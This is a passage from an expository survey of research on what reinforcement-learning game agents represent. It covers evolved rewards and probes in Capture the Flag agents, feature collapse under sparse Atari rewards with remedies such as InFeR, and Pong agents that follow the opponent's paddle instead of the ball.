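J_inner(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w(ρ_t) ]

The weights themselves have a different objective. Together with training settings such as the learning rate, written φ, they should maximise the chance of winning:

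J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins, after training with w and φ)

Suppose one agent's weights are 1 for picking up the flag and 3 for capturing it, and a capture takes 150 steps from the pick-up. At the pick-up, the discounted reward for the whole sequence is 1 + 0.99¹⁵⁰ × 3, or about 1.66. For a second agent with these weights swapped, it is about 3.22, nearly all of it from the pick-up. The second agent collects more reward but has less reason to bring the flag home, so it will probably lose to the first.

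Population-based training uses match results to improve the weights on the 13 events. DeepMind trained 30 agents in parallel, in matches with teammates and opponents of similar skill. From time to time it compared two agents' ratings, and if one was likely enough to lose to the other, it copied the other's network, event weights and settings. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction, and the agent trained for at least 1,000 matches before the next change of this kind. Match results therefore affect which networks and event weights are kept, while rewards for the 13 events drive the gradual adjustments within each network.

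Jaderberg and colleagues call the full agent FTW, short for "For The Win". Its memory consists of two recurrent networks, one that updates at every step and another every several steps, and an external store that the agent can write to and read from later.

### Comparing the training signals

The agent rewarded only for the final result stayed close to the level of random play throughout training. Besides the discount, a likely reason is that players who move at random seldom capture a flag, so most of their matches are draws, which give a reward of 0.

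Another agent was rewarded with Quake's standard points, which people had set by hand. It improved but levelled off below strong human players. The FTW agents trained for about 450,000 matches. They passed average human players after about 100,000 matches and strong ones after about 180,000, according to the skill curves in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

Reflexes account for part of this lead. The FTW agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags succeeded, compared with 48% for humans. But strong human players still won only 21% of matches against other agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds.

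The agents in this comparison differ in more than their reward. The supplement to the 2018 study describes intermediate versions and gives test results for most of them on "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the versions below had trained on fetch, and each team consisted of two copies of the same agent.

| Reward | Training partners | Memory | Flags per match in fetch |
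|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | Copies of itself | One recurrent network | – |
| Hand-set points | Copies of itself | One recurrent network | 9 |
| Hand-set points | Population | One recurrent network | 14 |
| Evolved weights | Population | One recurrent network | 23 |
| Evolved weights (FTW) | Population | Two speeds and external store | 37 |

Evolving the reward raised the score by nine flags when the memory design and the type of training partner stayed the same. Changing the memory then added 14 more. Fetch rewards only navigation and coordination, so the relative gains could differ in a full match, but the better reward was clearly not the only reason for FTW's success. For comparison, an FTW agent trained on fetch itself scored 44 flags.

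### Reading 200 facts from the agent's memory

To find out what the agents represented, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the match, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for 200 features in total. The game engine supplied the true answers. For each feature, the researchers trained a probe, a logistic regression that predicted the answer from the activations of the agent's recurrent networks. They used 4.5 million game situations, gave "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, and tested each probe on held-out matches. Because maps vary between matches, a probe could not succeed by memorising one map's layout.

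The metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen situation where the answer is "yes" higher than one where it is "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

The probe for "both flags are stray" scored 91% on the FTW agent and 70% on the agent that trained against itself with hand-set points. This variable combines the status of two flags, which may both be out of sight. Both agents had the same flag display on their screens, so the display alone cannot explain the 21-percentage-point difference.

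The questions about the future are weaker evidence than they may seem. At 15 steps a second, 20 frames cover at most 1.3 seconds, and much of the game does not change in that time. If a teammate has the flag now, it will usually still have it a second later, so a probe can often predict the future from information about the present. The same applies to the past, which the FTW agent's activations encoded particularly well, although some of those questions, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", also need a longer memory.

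Probes at different stages of training show the order in which facts became decodable. The agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate. The evolved reward weights changed in a similar order. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. The changing rewards may have determined which facts the network learned next. Alternatively, the flag may be useful sooner because a player can score with it alone, and this may have shaped both the weights and the network's features.

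### A neuron for "my teammate has the flag"

Jaderberg and colleagues found that a few facts could each be read from a single neuron, whereas a linear probe can combine hundreds. One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. Another responded when an opponent had taken the agent's own flag.

The information about the teammate was already in the network after about 45,000 matches, spread over many neurons. The single neuron appeared at around 200,000 matches. By then the agents had surpassed strong human players, so they did not need a dedicated neuron to play well. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023) describes comparable neurons, each with a recognisable role, in the memory of an agent that learned to follow another player between goals in a different game.

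To find such neurons, the researchers looked for the neuron and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no" for each fact. They counted a neuron as distinctly selective if this rule was more than 97% accurate over 100 matches against scripted opponents. The FTW agent had four such neurons, and the self-play agent with hand-set points had two. Because the rule uses only one neuron and one threshold, it is much less likely than an ordinary probe to match a fact by chance. For a rare event, however, a rule that always predicts "no" can also reach 97%. That is unlikely to explain the teammate neuron, since pairs of FTW agents captured 16 more flags per match on average than pairs of human players, and every capture requires carrying a flag across the map.

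The researchers also calculated how sensitive some of these neurons were to each pixel on the screen. In one example, the neuron for "an opponent is holding the flag" was sensitive first to the opponent with the flag and then to both opponents. After a player was tagged and the flag was returned, it was most sensitive to the information displayed on the screen. In that example, the neuron evidently drew on both the scene and the display.

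Sensitivity of this kind does not show how the neuron affects the agent's behaviour. Jaderberg and colleagues did not switch the teammate neuron on or off to see whether the agent then behaved as if its teammate had the flag. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on other agents, with mostly negative results. Logistic regression found directions in an agent's memory that predicted its partner's choice of corridor, but adding most of these directions to the memory changed the agent's policy no more than adding a random vector did. The exception was the direction for the right-hand corridor, which had 1.35 times the effect of the random vector. The proposed explanation is that the direction that best predicts a variable need not be the one the policy uses.

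### Human concepts in the reward

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the agent's knowledge as emerging spontaneously from reinforcement learning, because nobody trained it to answer the 200 questions. That is true of the questions, but many of them concern the same things as the events that gave the agent its reward. These are the 13 events, with the sign that each evolved weight started with and the standard Quake points:

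| Event | Sign of evolved weight | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| My teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | + | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent who did not have it | + | 1 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned the flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returned the flag | + | 0 |
| The opponents captured the flag | − | 0 |
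| The opponents picked up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents returned the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tagged me while I had the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tagged me while I did not have it | − | 0 |

Evolution could change how much each event mattered but not whether it was good or bad, because raising or lowering a number by 20% never changes its sign. The designers therefore decided both which events in Capture the Flag were worth noticing and which side each one helped.

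The reward also reaches the FTW agent's network through its input, which at every step includes the reward from the step before. Suppose the agent's reward weight is 2 for "my teammate picked up the flag" and 5 for "my teammate captured the flag". A neuron that turns on after a reward of 2 and off after a reward of 5 would then be right much of the time about whether the teammate has the flag. It would be wrong when an opponent tagged the teammate, because none of the 13 events covers that. The network would have to get this information from the screen.

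Under the standard Quake points, an agent earns nothing when a teammate picks up the flag. Representing this event is still of some use to the agent, because its value function has to predict the 5 points for a capture that may follow.

A similar difference might partly explain the result for stray flags. The agent's own flag becomes stray when the agent tags an opponent carrying it, and the opponents' flag becomes stray when an opponent tags the agent while the agent is carrying it. The evolved rewards cover both events, but the hand-set Quake points cover only the first, so the agent trained on those points had less help in learning when both flags were on the ground.

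Every agent in the study also trained on two other tasks. The first was to learn how to change the pixels in different parts of the image. The second was to predict the next reward from three successive images, with equal numbers of rewarding and unrewarding moments. This second task trains the network to recognise whatever comes just before a reward, which for an FTW agent includes the lead-up to every event in the table. The agent that received only the final result had almost nothing to predict.

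Some of what the agent learned does not correspond to a rewarded event. It gets no reward for entering a base, yet its own base was the first thing it learned about. Once the FTW agent had found the entrances to the two bases on an indoor map, most of the memories it retrieved were ones it had stored at those entrances. Flags start and finish in the bases, so an agent needs to find the bases to earn its other rewards. The agent's knowledge of bases is better evidence that reward alone can lead a network to human concepts than the neuron for the teammate's flag, because that neuron closely matches an entry in the scoring table.

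### New maps and persistent opponents

The agents trained in teams of two, but they also played successfully in teams of one to four, on larger maps, and alongside human teammates.

After six hours of practice as a team on one complicated map, two professional games testers could consistently beat a pair of FTW agents. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, then coordinated by voice to bring the flag home another way. When every match had a new map again, the testers won only 25% of matches. The agents' weights were fixed, so unlike the testers, they could not learn from one match to the next. The researchers did not probe the agents during these matches, so it is unclear whether the agents' features stopped tracking the game or their policy just kept to familiar routes.

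### How much the win signal taught

Jaderberg and colleagues later wrote that the agents learned "all from a single reinforcement signal per match". This describes the outer objective, but the policy itself learned from rewards during play, and the agent trained with only one signal per match failed. The study is therefore good evidence that a win-or-loss signal can tune denser rewards, but it doesn't show that such a signal is enough to produce features for flags and teammates.

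It also doesn't show that sparse reward always fails. OpenAI (2018) trained agents for Dota 2, a battle game in which each player controls a hero. The usual reward consisted mostly of figures that human players watch, such as wealth, kills and deaths, so human concepts entered through the reward there too. But in an experiment with one hero on each side, an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing reached the level of semi-professional players. It learned about ten times more slowly than usual and ended up weaker than the best agent, with a skill rating of 70 compared with 90.

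The discount may be one reason for the different outcome. For its later five-player agents, OpenAI chose discounts at which a reward takes between 46 seconds and five minutes to lose half its value, instead of 4.6 seconds. The Dota agents also had an easier start because their input, a list of about 20,000 numbers, already included many game variables, such as positions and health, that a Capture the Flag agent must extract from pixels.

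Dota agents also learned a human tactic called creep blocking, in which a player stands in the way of friendly computer-controlled soldiers to slow their advance. OpenAI had taught it to its one-on-one agent with a special reward, but a two-on-two agent later learned it without one. This is evidence only about behaviour, since OpenAI did not report probing the network for a matching feature.

Probing the intermediate Capture the Flag agents would test more cleanly what reward contributes. The two population-trained agents with a single recurrent network differ only in whether their reward was hand-set or evolved, so running the 200 probes on both would remove the difference in memory that complicates comparing the 91% and 70% results. Researchers could also train FTW agents with the reward weights for a teammate's pick-ups and captures fixed at zero. If the neuron for "my teammate has the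 flag" still appeared, it would have to be because that information helps the agent earn other rewards. The published probe results also leave out the agent that learned nothing from winning and losing. Work on Atari agents in that position has found that their features can collapse without reward.

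## Atari games with rare rewards: features that collapse

Some Atari 2600 games give almost no points, so an agent gets little feedback, much like the Capture the Flag agent that learned only from wins and losses. Researchers have examined several agents in these games, and in some agents, training without reward damaged the features the network started with.

### Labels from the console's memory

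Probing for a variable requires its true value on every frame, but an Atari game outputs only pictures and a score. The console keeps the rest of the game's state in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated program code for 22 games to work out which byte holds which variable. Their benchmark, AtariARI, provides about 300 labels, such as the ball's coordinates in Pong and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge.

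The probes are linear classifiers that choose among 256 answers, one for each value a byte can take. This is a strict test, because a guess that puts the ball one pixel away is as wrong as one that puts it across the screen. Anand and colleagues compared networks of the same design that had learned in different ways:

- The VAE compresses each frame and reconstructs it.
- Pixel prediction produces the next frame.
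- CPC learns to tell a frame that really came later from frames taken from elsewhere.
- ST-DIM, their own method, makes a similar comparison between small patches of the screen.

These are the average F1 scores on frames from random play:

| Variables | Untrained | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
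| The player's character | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects were the hardest for every method. A ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the error of a network that reconstructs or predicts pixels.

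None of the networks in the table learned from reward. Anand and colleagues tested reward-trained features only in an appendix, using PPO agents that had trained for 50 million frames. These features scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network's features on the same frames and 0.11 for always guessing the most common value. The PPO features scored below the untrained network's in 20 of the 22 games.

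An agent can play well and still score low on this test. The Pong agent won by the maximum 21 points, yet its features scored 0.09. The largest drop from the untrained network came in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent earned no points. Its features scored 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the untrained network and 0.08 for guessing. In the three games where the agent's average score was zero, its features scored an average of 0.34 lower than the untrained network's, compared with 0.08 lower in the other 19 games. These results cover only one training algorithm, and Anand and colleagues call them preliminary.

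Reward-trained features can be more informative when play depends on the whole image. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) probed agents that learned to solve sliding-tile puzzles from images. Agents whose features encoded tile positions more accurately tended to learn the puzzle faster, although this correlation does not show which caused the other.

### Why zero reward shrinks features

The value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. For all states at once, this gives

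V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

Here R lists the expected immediate reward in each state under the agent's current policy, P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. If the agent never receives a reward under that policy, R is zero everywhere, and so is V. The network's training target is then zero for every screen.

The network calculates its estimate as V(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features in the last hidden layer and w is a list of output weights. It can output zero by shrinking either one. The training rule changes the features by

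φ(s) ← φ(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))w

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the step size.

Suppose an agent moves through three rooms in order, and the game ends after room 3. Jumping in room 3 would earn a reward of 1, but the current policy never jumps. Each room has two features, and the second happens to mark room 3. Output 1 estimates the value from the first feature alone, with weights (1, 0). A second output, if there is one, estimates it from the second feature alone, with weights (0, 1). The output weights stay fixed, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5.

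| | At the start | After 20 updates, one output | After 20 updates, two outputs | After 20 more updates with the reward, two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.81, 0.81) |
| Room 2 | (−0.4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.90, 0.90) |
| Room 3 | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Independent directions | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With one output, the first feature disappears but the marker for room 3 remains, because the output does not depend on it. Both features disappear when there are two outputs, and the network can no longer distinguish the rooms.

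Once the agent starts to jump, R becomes (0, 0, 1), so V becomes (0.81, 0.9, 1), as the last column shows. Both features turn into copies of the value, so a red and a blue version of room 2 with the same value would have identical features. The first reward thus restores differences in value, but not the other information the network has lost.

### The theorem and real networks

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general result that the features of every state converge to zero if the reward is zero and the network has infinitely many outputs with random, fixed weights.

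The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, whereas real training takes steps of a finite size. It also lets each state's features change independently, while a real network uses the same weights for every screen. The most important assumption is that the output weights are fixed. Lyle (2022) points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that an agent can also predict zero by shrinking its output weights, which nearly stops the features from changing. When Lyle let the output weights learn in a small grid game, the features changed differently than in the theorem. Collapse is therefore a risk in real networks, but the theorem doesn't show that it has to happen.

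In the three-room example, the features recover as soon as a reward arrives, but in real networks they may not. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. In a simple case that Lyle describes, every unit has a negative input on every screen and the output weights are zero. No error, however large, then changes any weight, so the network cannot learn from its first reward. A network that also outputs zero on every screen but has active units can learn from the same reward easily.

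### Feature rank in Atari agents

Lyle and colleagues measured collapse by recording the last hidden layer on thousands of screens and counting the independent directions in which the features exceeded a small threshold. They call this number the feature rank, which corresponds to the last row of the table above.

The experiment compared three agents that learn Q-values. Double DQN makes one prediction per action, while QR-DQN predicts many points of the distribution of future reward for each action. The third agent was a double DQN that also predicted the values of randomly generated rewards. Each agent had three runs on Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer has to get past a series of hazards before earning any points, and three on Pong, where points come often.

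Feature rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, and it fell most in QR-DQN. This fits the theory, since QR-DQN has many outputs that all train towards zero. The agent with made-up rewards kept a higher feature rank in Montezuma's Revenge and also scored more points.

Lyle and colleagues then studied Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, in the games where it fails to reach human level. Agents with a low feature rank scored less than half the average human score, while agents with a high rank tended to do better. In one run on a version of Pong without penalties for lost points, the features collapsed early, and the agent began to improve only after they recovered.

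Lyle and colleagues conclude from this evidence that a high enough feature rank is necessary for progress, but not sufficient. But finding rewards could also raise an agent's feature rank, because it gives the agent more varied values to predict. Rank also dropped in most of the 57 standard Atari games after the first 10 million frames of Rainbow's training, so a decline doesn't always prevent learning.

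Feature rank does not measure whether features match human concepts either. A linear probe can sometimes amplify a feature that is too small to count toward the rank, and a network with many large features may encode nothing that players would name. Lyle and colleagues did not probe for game variables. The closest evidence is the PPO agent's score of 0.07 in Montezuma's Revenge, which comes from a different kind of agent.

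### Keeping the initial features with InFeR

To test whether collapse causes failure, Lyle and colleagues tried to prevent it. Their method, Initial Feature Regularization or InFeR, adds ten outputs to the network and saves a copy of the network from before training. It then adds this penalty to the training loss:

Σ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

Here gᵢ is one of the added outputs, x is a screen, θ is the current set of weights and θ₀ is the initial set. The factor β, which was 100 in the main tests, multiplies the initial outputs. The network has to keep reproducing these varied numbers even when every reward is zero, so its features cannot all vanish.

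Double DQN never earned any reward in Montezuma's Revenge during training. Adding InFeR let it overtake ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames, although it still explored only by taking occasional random actions. InFeR also greatly improved Rainbow in that game and raised its average performance across the 57 games. Most of the gains were in games where Rainbow was far below human level.

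InFeR slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, removed or reversed this disadvantage. Lyle and colleagues infer that InFeR's penalty used up capacity that smaller networks needed to predict values.

Giving Rainbow the outputs of a separate, random network as extra features did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the whole network learns, not merely by making random features available to the last layer.

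Preserving initial features may be useful because an untrained image network already separates many screens. Its features scored 0.68 in Montezuma's Revenge on the AtariARI test. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that PPO agents can learn to play from random visual features that stay fixed throughout training. InFeR may therefore preserve much of what a probe could read at the start, but this needs a direct test. InFeR has no mechanism for favouring keys or doors over the pattern of the walls.

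### Three effects of rare reward

An agent can play a game like Montezuma's Revenge poorly for at least three reasons. It may seldom reach the states that matter, fail to connect a reward with the actions that earned it, or have features that deteriorated before the reward arrived.

A mathematical model isolates the effect of seldom reaching the reward. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, study an agent that must finish each episode near a target. Let d be the distance by which the agent initially misses, in units of the target's effective size. For large d, the learning time is proportional to

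e^(d²/2) / d²

Increasing d from 4 to 6 multiplies the learning time by nearly 10,000. Dividing the same movement into more steps only adds a later phase in which the agent makes its path more efficient. The model has no hidden layers, so collapsing features cannot explain the slowdown.

The model probably understates the problem of credit assignment, because it leaves out how earlier actions in many games affect the situations the agent meets later, as when a key opens a door. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) studied tasks with necessary steps that earn no reward. The further these steps were from the eventual reward, the worse the learned policy. Algorithms designed to discover subgoals did no better than general ones.

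The InFeR experiments are evidence of damage to features, because they changed only the training loss and kept the same rule for choosing random actions. They don't completely isolate this effect, because new features also change which actions the agent rates highest, and therefore what it encounters. Lyle describes this as a feedback loop in which better predictions lead to more informative behaviour, which improves the predictions.

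Results from exploration methods are no easier to interpret. Many of these methods give the agent a bonus for finding something new. The bonus could lead the agent to new rooms, but it also makes R nonzero, which could protect the features from collapse. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most such methods still fail to score in Montezuma's Revenge, although its own method made progress within 20 million steps.

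A cleaner test would train a fresh network on the old agent's stored experience. If the fresh network learned from the rewards in it and the old one could not, damaged features would be the likely cause. Resetting an agent's weights while keeping its stored experience comes close to this test. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) did this every 200,000 steps for simulated robots with noisy sensors, and the resets improved learning on the two harder of three tasks. In the most difficult settings, however, the main problem was that value estimates grew out of control, rather than a gradual loss of the network's ability to learn. Their tasks did not have sparse rewards, but the same explanation could apply to games that do.

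### Auxiliary prediction tasks

An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that the network makes from the same features. Evolved rewards, like those in Capture the Flag, and rewards built from named concepts change what the agent tries to achieve. An auxiliary task leaves the reward alone and adds another term to the training loss:

L = L_reward + βL_auxiliary

As long as the agent finds no reward, the first term trains it to output zero on every screen, but the second can still train it to produce different outputs on different screens.

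In the three-room game, for example, suppose output 1 must predict the value of the random rewards (0.5, −1, 0.3), and output 2 the value of (1, 0.2, −0.5). By the same formula as before, the features settle at (−0.16, 0.78) in room 1, (−0.73, −0.25) in room 2 and (0.30, −0.50) in room 3. They have two independent directions and distinguish all three rooms, although the agent has never received a real reward.

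Extra outputs help only if their targets are not zero. Lyle shows that predicting the real value many times, or under several policies or discounts, leads to the same collapse when the reward is zero. Made-up rewards avoid this collapse, but they can interfere with the real task when reward is plentiful, as they did in Seaquest.

Another common task is to predict the network's own features at the next step. A network can do this perfectly by giving every state the same features. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) tested this task on images containing zero to eight objects. Training on this task alone collapsed all the images into one cluster, and training only to predict a reward with two possible values separated them coarsely. Combining the two produced nine clusters, one for each number of objects. Under the combined loss, two states can share features only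 if they give the same reward and lead to states that also share features, so differences in later rewards can keep two states' features distinct.

The benefit depends on the algorithm. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) added a task of this kind to agents for 26 Atari games and measured effective rank, another estimate of how many directions the features use. Effective rank rose from 43 to 1,257 for one algorithm and from 466 to 912 for a second, but only from 519 to 527 for a third.

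An auxiliary task can also specify which variables the network should keep. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 60 grid games with a single reward at the end. A second set of agents also had to fill in a short description of their position, goal, current subgoal, progress and inventory. The simulator supplied the correct answers during training, but the agents never received them as input.

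The features of ordinary PPO agents lost rank, while those of agents with the extra task did not. The extra task improved results in all 15 games of medium difficulty and in 40% of the hard ones. Both types of agent solved the easy games and failed the hardest. Probes also needed less data to learn several game variables from the features of agents with the extra task. One of these variables was whether the target was visible, which probes could not easily learn from ordinary PPO's features even though the answer was in the agent's current view.

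Success may explain some of the higher rank, since Nasir and colleagues note that rank also rises when an agent learns to complete a task. The agents trained on human-named variables, so the probe results don't show that reward leads an agent to those concepts. They also don't show that the policy uses each variable.

Without such labels, an auxiliary task preserves whatever helps with its own prediction, which may have little to do with good play. In the AtariARI tests on Boxing, CPC had an F1 score of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the player's horizontal and vertical position. The clock changes steadily, so it is almost enough on its own to show which frame came later. Pixel prediction scored only 0.27 for the clock but 0.54 and 0.43 for the player's position, because a boxer takes up far more of the screen than the clock's digits.

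## Pong: following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

Pong gives points often, and most agents learn to win it easily. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found agents that win by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, even though a player loses a point by missing the ball. These agents lose badly once the opponent stops following the ball.

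### Why the opponent's position reveals the ball's

In Atari's Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the other player misses the ball. The first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

The console moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height is therefore almost the same as the ball's, with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996.

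This is the same kind of coincidence as in the key grid, where an agent could tell from its location whether it had the key. The opponent's paddle may even be an easier cue to learn than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues think the paddle is more reliable because the ball flickers on the screen. The paddle is also larger, and small objects were the hardest to decode in the tests on 22 Atari games.

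Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because one of their agents chose its moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. In the game state they examined, the agent chose a move by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

### Two policies with the same score

A small example shows why the score doesn't reveal this. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so suppose that it returns any ball that arrives within 8 pixels of its centre. One policy moves the paddle to the ball's height, and the other moves it to the opponent's height. The opponent follows the ball with a lag of 3 pixels. These are four of its shots, with heights in pixels:

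| Shot | Opponent hits the ball at | Ball reaches the agent at | Opponent's height by then, if it follows the ball | Opponent's height by then, if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 130 | 127 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 70 | 73 | 150 |
| 4 | 90 | 160 | 157 | 90 |

In the ordinary game, the policy that follows the ball and the policy that copies the opponent both return all four shots, since copying puts the paddle only 3 pixels off each time. If the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, the policy that follows the ball still returns everything, but the one that copies the opponent misses three shots by 70 or 80 pixels and returns only the second shot, which was almost level. As long as the opponent keeps moving, the score doesn't favor either policy.

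### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues tested trained agents in two altered versions of Pong without training them further. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the ordinary image-based agents and the agents with decision trees fell to the level of random play, about −21. In the other version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

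In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran the second test on agents trained with six algorithms. Two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, train a policy directly, while the other four learn the value of each action. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary game.

| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
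|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA is the exception. It was weaker than most of the other agents in the ordinary game, but its performance fell little when the opponent stopped. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting and correcting training data may help, but it also used a more complex network, and they did not test these differences separately. Some agents trained with the same reward therefore depended on the opponent much less than others.

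An invisible opponent produces screens that never occur in training, so an agent might fail for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. A static opponent is a better test because every object looks as it did in training and only the combination of positions is unusual.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO agents trained in ordinary Pong with PPO agents trained against the static opponent from the start. The first group scored 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the static opponent, while the second group scored 18.1 against the static opponent. The second group could not learn the ball's height from the opponent while the ball was coming towards them, so they presumably tracked the ball itself. Both groups had the same reward and type of network. The first group probably failed to learn to rely on the ball because the opponent's paddle matched the ball's height in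 their training games.

### Why importance maps looked reassuring

An importance map marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Maps for the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer could easily conclude that the agents understood the game, since a good player watches the ball, positions a paddle to meet it and tries to hit it past the opponent.

A map shows where the network gets its information but not how the network combines that information. An agent that follows the ball needs to see the ball and its own paddle, and may also watch the opponent to aim its shots. An agent that follows the opponent needs to see both paddles, and may also use the ball's horizontal position to time its movement. So the map could highlight all three objects in either case. The decision tree was more informative because it showed which two heights the agent compared.

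The HackAtari study draws the same lesson from CoinRun, a platform game whose agents head for the end of the level instead of the coin. In both cases, changing the game revealed a problem that importance maps had not.

### Simplified versions of 17 games

The tool that makes these changes, also called HackAtari, rewrites the console's memory while a game runs. To create the static opponent, it resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. By 2025, the tool offered more than 224 variations of 33 games.

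Blüml and colleagues tested their agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations were meant to make the game easier, or to change its appearance without making it harder. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Frostbite, the ice blocks that the player jumps between are aligned and don't move. Overall, every algorithm did worse on the variations.

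To compare games with different scoring, the study measures each change relative to random play:

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. In Pong, DQN's fall from 19 to −15 comes to −86%, and IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 comes to −10%.

On the 15 games that people also played in the study, IMPALA's performance fell by more than half on 10, and the other algorithms did even worse. In nine of the 10, IMPALA's raw score dropped sharply. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62 but random play's score rose more, from 63 to 90.

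The human players were volunteers from an online recruitment site. After excluding people who stopped playing, skipped a phase or had technical problems, the researchers had data from 128 of the 160 who completed the study. (The study gives 134 in one place, but its account of the exclusions supports 128.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then the variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

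In Pong, the average human score rose from −15.2 to −12.2. This is a 55% gain under the formula because these beginners started only about five points above random play. Their scores are evidence that a static opponent doesn't make the game harder. But DQN's score after its collapse was still close to theirs, so the results don't show that people play this version much better than the agents.

### From a falling score to a missing concept

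Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They argue that the variations are no harder for people, so an agent that had learned to play for the right reasons would keep its score. This argument is fairly convincing for Pong, where the decision tree and the retrained agents support it. In other games, a score can fall for reasons other than shortcuts.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. An ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. A PPO agent that saw the objects as plain shapes without colour scored 259 before the change and 256 after it. The ordinary agent's feature failed to generalise to a new colour, but this does not show that the agent was following something other than the ball. It may have been tracking the ball with a feature that responded only to the original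 colour.

The problem is different in Kangaroo, where the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. The simplified version removes the monkeys and coconuts, so the way up is safe. With this change, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while IMPALA's fell from 6,244 to 0.

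In the first HackAtari study, PPO agents scored 0 in this version even when they had trained on it. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never found the reward for reaching the top. The change that made the game easier for people also made its reward sparser. People don't need an early reward to try climbing, because they can guess that a kangaroo separated from her joey should fetch it. The score of 0 shows that the agents lacked this knowledge or any reason to explore upwards, but it is only weak evidence about whether they could represent where the joey was.

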